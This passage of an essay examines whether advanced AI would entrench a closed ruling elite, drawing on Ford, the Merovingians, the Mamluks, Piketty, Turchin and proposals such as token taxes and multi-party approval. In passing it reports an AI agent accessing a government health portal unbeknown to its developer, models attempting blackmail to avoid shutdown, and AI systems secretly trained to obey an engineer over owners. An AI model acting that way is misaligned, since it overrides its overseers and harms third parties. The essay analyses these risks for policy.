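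These histories suggest that owners lose control when they are scattered, and that ignorance alone does little to weaken their control. Thousands of small shareholders could not act together against a few managers, as Mosca would have predicted. Henry Ford and his family owned all of their company and kept control of it, although no one person could have followed everything its factories did. The founders of today's AI companies are closer to Ford than to AT&T's shareholders. Means would have recognised the special share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority on general matters. Hired managers are therefore unlikely to push AI founders aside in the way Burnham expected.

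### How much the companies have handed over

AI introduces a new separation between the people who control a company and the systems that do its work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

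Anthropic produced these figures itself, and they measure who did the work, not who understood it. Programmers can understand code that Claude wrote by reviewing it, but they may not be able to review all of it if the amount of code grows much faster than the staff. Anthropic also delegated part of the measurement to its own models, which rated how much of the research Claude led.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, so for about two months it couldn't have investigated what the agent had done or warned the Australian government. This is stronger evidence of detachment than the share of code, since the company missed something its own system had done. But we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

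### Obedient and disobedient systems

Whether owners lose power through such ignorance depends on whether their systems obey them. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, an owner could know nothing about how the systems work and still get results, like a passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go. This owner would be detached from how the systems work but would not have lost any power.

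Now suppose the systems pursue their own aims when these conflict with the owner's instructions. The owner still holds the shares, and the profits may keep arriving for a while, but the important decisions no longer follow the owner's wishes. In Means's terms, the owner has ownership without control. "AI elite" would be the wrong name for such owners, because an elite consists of people who can shape major decisions. Their position would be one form of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

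The argument that AI could concentrate power in a closed elite depends on the AI obeying its owners. A writer who predicts both that a few owners will rule through AI and that nobody will be able to control it is describing two different futures. Owners who rule through AI could be detached from the people and from the results of their decisions, but they could not have completely lost control of the systems.

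Owners may be unable to tell which of these situations they are in. Dahl pointed out that we can see who has power only when two sides want different things, and this also applies to an owner and an AI system. A system that has carried out a thousand routine orders may never have received one that conflicted with its aims. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which current models, under certain artificial conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary work. Arbel and colleagues also note that a model's goals come from its training, its instructions and its stored memories, which no person fully controls or observes.

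Owners who don't understand how their AI works could also lose power even if it obeyed perfectly. An engineer who understood the training could secretly make the system obey him instead of the owner. There would still be an elite, but with a different member in charge. Veblen's engineers could not have done this, because a steel mill cannot be trained to obey one person over another.

### Rulers who lost power to their servants

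Rulers have often lost power to people they relied on. The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, relied on an official called the mayor of the palace. He began as the head of the royal household and gradually took over the distribution of land and the command of the army, so nobles who wanted rewards turned to him. By the end of the seventh century the mayors held most of the power, but they still governed in the name of a king, because other nobles would obey a Merovingian more readily than one of their own. When a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on a throne in the 650s, rivals captured Grimoald and killed him. Charles Martel governed without any king from 737 until his death in 741, but his sons then found it useful to appoint one. Pippin, one of those sons, finally deposed the last Merovingian in 751 and took the crown with the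 pope's approval.

The kings kept their title for decades after losing most of their control. They were probably less weak than the story suggests, because much of the story comes from writers who served Pippin's family. But the example shows that a title can remain useful to the people who have taken the power that came with it. AI systems that controlled a company might likewise leave its human owners in place, since courts and banks deal with human owners. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, still requires directors to be human.

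In Egypt the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkic slaves and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks. Most of his other troops had once deserted him, and he wanted men who depended on him alone. The Mamluks served him well until he died in 1249, during a war against French crusaders. His son Turanshah gave positions to his own followers and threatened his father's men, who killed him in May 1250. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Their loyalty had been to al-Salih himself, and he could not pass it on to his son. The owner of a perfectly obedient AI would also face the question of whether its obedience would pass to an heir or to a buyer of the company.

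These examples are not a fair sample, because historians remember the servants who seized power better than those who did not. The Ottoman sultans relied on a corps of soldiers, the janissaries, for more than four centuries. The janissaries killed Osman II in 1622 and helped to depose several other sultans, but they always replaced one member of the dynasty with another. Mahmud II was able to destroy the corps in 1826 because he had loyal artillery troops to use against it, whereas the last Merovingians had no other force to turn to.

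The owner of an AI system might have a similar option. A company could use a rival's model to check its own, and replace its own if it failed. That protection would be weaker if every available model shared the same fault, or if the company relied on one model so heavily that it could not switch.

The comparison has limits. Pippin and the Mamluks wanted wealth, safety and positions for their families, and an AI system may have none of these goals. But they also needed other people to accept them, which gave those people some influence over what they did. A disobedient AI that could do its own work might not need anyone's acceptance.

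### Delegating to people and delegating to AI

Leaders of large organisations have never understood everything in them. Presidents cannot check the wiring of a submarine, and chief executives do not read all their companies' contracts. They have kept power despite this, so anyone who claims that ignorance about AI would remove them from power needs to explain why.

Leaders who didn't understand what was happening in their organisations have sometimes lost them. From 1992 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses from his employer, Barings Bank, while its directors in London failed to understand how he was apparently making so much money. By the time they found out in February 1995, he had lost £827 million, and the bank collapsed. Barings took more than two years to discover the losses, so OpenAI's two months is not unusually slow by the standards of human organisations.

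Leaders usually manage without detailed knowledge because they can check results and dismiss people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that a legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. Legislators who are not economists can hire economists who can follow the bank's reasoning. Rost argues that this arrangement depends on the minds on each side being roughly similar. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, it might understand them much better than they understood it, and they could no longer tell whether it was serving them.

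Rost tests this idea on a hypothetical superintelligence with limited powers of government, using six requirements that include accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the system. The system fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures but not the other two, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons and would lack real power to contest its decisions. Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work independently would start to fail together, because each relies on people being able to see what the system is doing. When an accountant misses a fraud, a journalist or a regulator may still find it. If all three relied on AI that they could not check, the same fault could mislead them all.

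This answer is strong for superintelligence but weaker for the systems of 2026. Engineers can still read the code that Claude writes, and OpenAI eventually found out about the Medicare portal. People can also judge a system without following its reasoning if the results are quick and clear. A chess player does not need to understand a program's moves to see that it wins. This works less well for a decision about pensions or war, where the results may take years to appear and fall mostly on other people. Owners who never met those people and suffered none of the harm would have to ask someone how the decision had turned out, and they might well ask the same AI that made it.

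## Whether AI would close the elite or open it

Owners who ruled through obedient AI systems would still die, quarrel and need successors. Whether their group stayed closed would depend on what newcomers needed to join it. One way in has long been to trade rare skills for money or office. If AI made those skills cheap, newcomers would need wealth instead, and most wealthy people would have inherited their money.

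### Inherited capital

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes more concentrated from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel (2025) revise this claim in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each new machine earned less and workers' wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

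This correction would stop if robots could do the workers' jobs. New machines would stay useful without new workers, and the share of income going to owners of capital would rise towards 100 per cent, from a historical range of 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries. Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of Americans held 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households owned, while the poorer half held 1 per cent. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in houses, which would gain little from automation.

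Founders of new companies can now use other people's money to overtake families who have been rich for a century, as Anthropic's founders did in about five years. Trammell and Patel expect this "wealth churn" to end once AI systems do the founders' work, because whoever owns the systems will also own the new companies. Large investors would still have an advantage, since many fast-growing firms sell shares only privately. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

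A small difference in returns adds up over time. Suppose two families each have $1 billion and reinvest everything they earn. One makes 7 per cent a year because it can buy into private firms, and the other makes 5 per cent. After fifty years their fortunes, in billions of dollars, are

1.07⁵⁰ ≈ 29.5 and 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5

If two families start with equal wealth and reinvest all their returns, and the first earns 7 per cent a year while the second earns 5, the first will be about 2.6 times as rich after 50 years and 6.6 times as rich after a century. It is also hard to catch up through investment alone. A family that started with a tenth of its rival's wealth would need about 122 years to draw level, even if it earned 7 per cent and the rival earned 5.

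Heirs have often broken up fortunes by dividing or spending them. Dividing a fortune need not leave heirs poorer than their parent was, since money invested at 5 per cent grows more than fourfold in thirty years, and each of three heirs could inherit more than their parent started with. Spending reduces a fortune more, but a trust can stop heirs from spending, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to make such restrictions easier to enforce. An heir who did waste the money could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when AI replaced labour, or to those of their heirs who saved most and took the right amount of risk.

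Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that workers' share of income would fall to nothing only in extreme cases, where people have no comparative advantage left in any task or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. For capital to keep growing that way, each new machine must always earn more than it loses in value plus the return savers demand for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because newer chips make it obsolete, and that savers might want 3 per cent. A machine would then have to earn more than 33 per cent a year, however many machines there already were. Faster progress in AI would raise that threshold by making old machines obsolete sooner. If returns ever fell below it, accumulation would stop, and workers might keep 20 or 30 per cent of all income.

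That is a good objection to the claim that all income would go to capital, but an elite could close long before that happened. If workers kept 30 per cent of income, their wages might pay for a comfortable life but not leave anyone enough savings to join the people who own the data centres. Entry depends on whether exceptional work still earns exceptional rewards, and Albrecht's model can't be used to settle that because all workers in it are alike.

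There is also little evidence yet that machines can multiply without workers. Trammell and Patel reason that if machines could, better technology would keep raising the economic growth rate, whereas growth in the richest economies has been fairly steady for centuries. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how economists could measure such a change.

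In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who debate the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption here is that human owners will keep what they own. In a critical comment under the essay, someone who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because AI systems will know much better than human investors which new assets are valuable.

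Even if nobody new could become rich, people without fortunes might still reach the top positions. Mills thought power came from positions in major institutions, and institutions can appoint people who aren't rich. AI could make these positions matter less, because an heir who owned the AI systems doing a company's work would depend less on its executives.

### How long a closed elite could last

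Venice's nobles controlled their republic for five hundred years after they began to close the Great Council, until Napoleon ended it in 1797. A largely closed elite can therefore last for centuries without AI.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence could let institutions pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Computers can copy a file exactly, so a detailed record of an institution's founding aims could survive indefinitely. AI systems as capable as people could then interpret and carry out those aims. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this would be technically possible.

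Regimes have often ended because a ruler died or a successor failed. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in November 1975, and the king he had chosen to succeed him helped restore free elections within two years. Oliver Cromwell's son Richard inherited power in England in 1658, but the army forced him out the following year. Other regimes fell because their supporters changed sides, as Romania's army did on 22 December 1989, three days before a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu.

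AI could remove all of these causes. A regime that ran on AI systems would not have to trust a son or a king to share the founder's aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how such a regime could prevent defection by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty that neither could break, though both might later regret it. A regime that ruled the whole world would not face a foreign army like the one that ended the Venetian republic.

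These mechanisms could also stop Pareto's circulation of elites, because loyal and capable AI systems could supply the resolve and ability that a declining elite has lost.

For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, however, its risk of falling would have to stay below about one in 1.4 million each year. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it would have an even chance of surviving for 69 years, and at 0.1 per cent, for about 690 years. No institution has ever come close to the reliability needed for a million years, so the claim rests only on reasoning about what machines could do.

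Competition with other states would make this kind of stability hard to maintain. A regime that never changed its loyal model would fall behind rivals that improved theirs, but each upgrade might change the model's aims. The scenario is therefore most plausible for a single world power, or for several powers that have agreed to stop competing. Fixed instructions would also have to cover situations the founders never imagined. If the AI interpreted the instructions freely, its decisions might drift from what the founders wanted. If living members of the elite could amend the instructions, they might quarrel over the changes.

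But a regime could do great harm in far less than a million years. If its risk of ending were about a third of one per cent a year, it would have an even chance of lasting 200 years, longer than anyone it had shut out would live.

### Ways in for outsiders

AI could also give outsiders expertise that only rich people can afford today. A tenant who can't pay a lawyer could use it to fight an eviction, and a small political party could analyse a budget without hiring economists.

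Some evidence suggests that AI helps less skilled people catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2023) that an AI assistant let customer-support staff resolve 14 per cent more problems an hour. New and less skilled workers improved by 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues offered an AI adviser to small-business owners in Kenya, owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while the others did about 8 per cent worse. The Kenyan result seems more relevant here, because joining an elite is more like building a business than answering customers' questions.

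Expertise is harder to sell when AI makes it cheap. A tenant may keep her home with the help of AI legal advice, but she can't get rich by selling advice that everyone else can get for almost nothing. AI could therefore make ordinary people more capable while closing off one of the main ways they used to rise.

Open-weight models could spread AI more widely. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models without their permission. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. That October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. A clear gap remained in September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis,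 while Xiaomi gave a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it described as ahead of other open-weight models.

Open-weight models make it hard for a few companies to deny AI to everyone else, but they don't give everyone equal power. A student and a corporation may use the same model, but the corporation can run a million copies at once. A three-month delay also matters more if progress speeds up. 80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so quickly that the leading developer pulls far ahead. The companies that publish their models could also stop once publication no longer helped them compete.

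New founders are the best evidence that entry to the elite was still open in 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies needed billions of dollars from larger ones such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. By supplying money and computing power, these larger firms helped decide which newcomers could compete. Disputes among them may create openings for newcomers with something to offer one of them.

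### Displaced professionals as a counter-elite

Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study political instability, also expects AI to make many skilled people's work less valuable, but he thinks the result will be upheaval. In his view, poor and angry people rarely overthrow a government without a counter-elite, people with the skills and connections of an elite, to organise them. Counter-elites form when a society educates more ambitious people than it has good positions for, which he calls elite overproduction. AI threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, so he expects it to create many potential rebels quickly.

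Turchin is most worried about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. By 2020 new lawyers' salaries had split into two groups, with about a quarter near $190,000 and half near $60,000, and many of the low earners had borrowed $160,000 or more to study. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers, and he expects AI to cause a "huge destabilizing shock" within about a decade.

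His general theory has had one notable success. In 2010 he predicted in *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would become less stable over the next decade. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev reported that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in all the countries they examined. This is weak evidence for the theory, because it covers only one decade and someone who knew only about the 2008 financial crisis might have made the same prediction.

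The list of revolutionary lawyers is much weaker evidence. Turchin himself says a law degree is the surest route to American political office for people who aren't extremely rich. If lawyers lead politics of every kind, they will often lead revolutions too, whether or not they are short of work.

American law schools offer a better test, and the result contradicts him. After jobs for new lawyers became scarce around 2010, the number of first-year students fell by about 30 per cent in five years, as many young people saw the poor prospects and chose something else. The country still had about 4 lawyers per 1,000 people in 2020. But AI may be harder to avoid, because it could make the alternatives worse at the same time.

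The model behind Turchin's forecast also gives a reason to doubt that unemployed professionals would be enough. It calculates political stress roughly as

popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Because the model multiplies these factors, stress stays low if any one of them is close to zero. A government that collected large revenues from AI companies could pay its police and give money to people who had lost their jobs, which would reduce two of the factors even if competition for top positions became fierce. A reader of Turchin's essay objected that the United States has too few angry young people for a revolution. Turchin agreed that the most "dangerous" age group was shrinking, but said other causes mattered more.

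Even a successful counter-elite might not open the elite, since its leaders could take the top positions and then shut everyone else out. It would also have to act early, because displaced lawyers could organise workers and soldiers while rulers still needed them, but would have few followers with any leverage once AI had replaced the workers and soldiers too. Turchin's upheaval could therefore come first, and the closure that Trammell and Patel describe could follow if the elite survived.

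### Proposals for dispersing control

Turchin hopes that reform can prevent a revolution. When a reader asked whether that was still possible in the United States, he pointed to the Progressive Era and the New Deal. Several proposals aim to stop AI from producing a closed elite, and each addresses a different part of the argument that it would.

| Proposal | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
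| Public shares in AI capital | Inherited wealth deciding who can join the elite |
| Taxes on AI use | The loss of public revenue when AI replaces workers |
| Approval of grave actions by several parties | A small group acting alone |
| AI that puts the law above its operator | Rulers no longer needing people who might refuse orders |
| Equal access for legislatures and courts | A few people having much better AI than those who check them |
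| Outside evaluators inside the companies | Owners and the public not knowing what the systems do |

Piketty's plan for a universal inheritance shows how public shares might work. According to a summary of a 2024 talk from Princeton (2025), he wants to give everyone €120,000 at age 25, funded by taxes on wealth and inheritance. A government could give people shares in AI companies instead of cash, so that their incomes would rise with the companies' profits. Piketty also points out that inequality has fallen a great deal before. The richest tenth of Europeans once received about half of all income and now receive about 30 per cent.

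Some people would sell or spend their shares, so Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on spending might be necessary. If the state held the shares and paid out the income, people would depend on politicians to keep paying. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by half, to $1,022. Shares may also bring income without control, as they do for Anthropic's ordinary shareholders.

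Trammell and Patel favour high taxes on capital that rise with wealth, to pay for redistribution and stop fortunes from diverging. In the example of the two families, a yearly tax of 2 per cent on the faster-growing fortune would cut its growth from 7 per cent to about 4.9. They would especially tax large inheritances. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they can spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

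Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, and the government takes half of all returns. Machines must then earn 8 per cent before tax, so firms buy fewer of them. Workers with fewer machines produce less, so their wages fall. Even a worldwide tax would not prevent this, since savers could spend their money instead of investing it. The objection matters as long as most people live on wages, but it is weaker in the fully automated economy Trammell and Patel have in mind, where almost all income comes from capital.

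They accept that the tax would slow growth, but they worry more about investors moving their money abroad. If two countries start with equal capital and all new investment goes to the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, and after only a year if it earns 100 per cent. A country that refused to join a global tax might grow so quickly that the others could no longer punish it.

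Irwin and colleagues would tax the use of AI instead. Companies already charge for their models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to every dollar of tokens sold, and the money would go to the country where the customer is. Poor countries with no AI companies would therefore get some revenue. Cloud companies, which run many of the models, would check how many tokens the AI companies had sold. If they could not verify the number, the government would charge according to average use of that type of model.

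The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A law firm that used AI to replace its junior lawyers might therefore pay nothing, although replacing workers is the reason for the tax. Irwin and colleagues also acknowledge that companies could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers, and that the United States could threaten countries that adopt it with tariffs, as it did when European governments taxed digital services. If the tax succeeded, it would protect public revenue but not citizens' bargaining power, because the government would still depend on revenue from AI.

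Requiring several people to approve grave actions, such as using force inside the country or retraining a military AI system, would make it harder for a small group to seize power. If three officials each have a 50 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order and decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 12.5 per cent. If the president appointed all three for their loyalty, they might all decide the same way, and the chance would still be 50 per cent. The rule must also cover whoever gives the order. At least two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from its silo, but the president alone can order the launch.

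*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among four actors: the people, the state, companies and certain advanced AI systems. It counts AI as a separate actor because such systems already make important decisions with little human involvement. But an AI system that obeyed its owner could not check that owner, so counting it separately might give one company the power of two actors.

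Training AI to follow the law even when its operator objects could replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers and officials have provided. But people in power can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, under threat from armed Nazis, gave Hitler's government the power to pass laws by itself, and an AI that followed the letter of the law would have obeyed those laws. Such an AI would also have no reason to refuse orders from an elite that closed itself off through lawful appointments and inheritance. 80,000 Hours also wants auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties.

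Legislatures and courts could check a government more easily if they had AI as good as the government's. If ministers used AI to write a 2,000-page bill overnight, members of parliament could use it to find out what the bill would do. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and auditors access to the best systems even when it is unsafe to release them to the public. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single country controls the computers. Access alone would not help if every institution used the same company's model and that model favoured the company. Government oversight that stops company executives from seizing power could also make it easier for officials to seize it.

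In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to allowing this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators on the premises could notice problems that a company had missed or wanted to hide. But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid $52 million in 2000, kept a large staff inside Enron's headquarters and still approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. American nuclear power plants have a better model. Their inspectors work at the plant full-time but answer to the federal regulator, which moves them after a few years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

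Most of these proposals need the agreement of people whose power they would limit, so timing matters. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while they still have reasons to care about citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power may be possible only before AI becomes far more capable than people. Until then, no company or country can be sure of winning, so each may still want limits on the winner.
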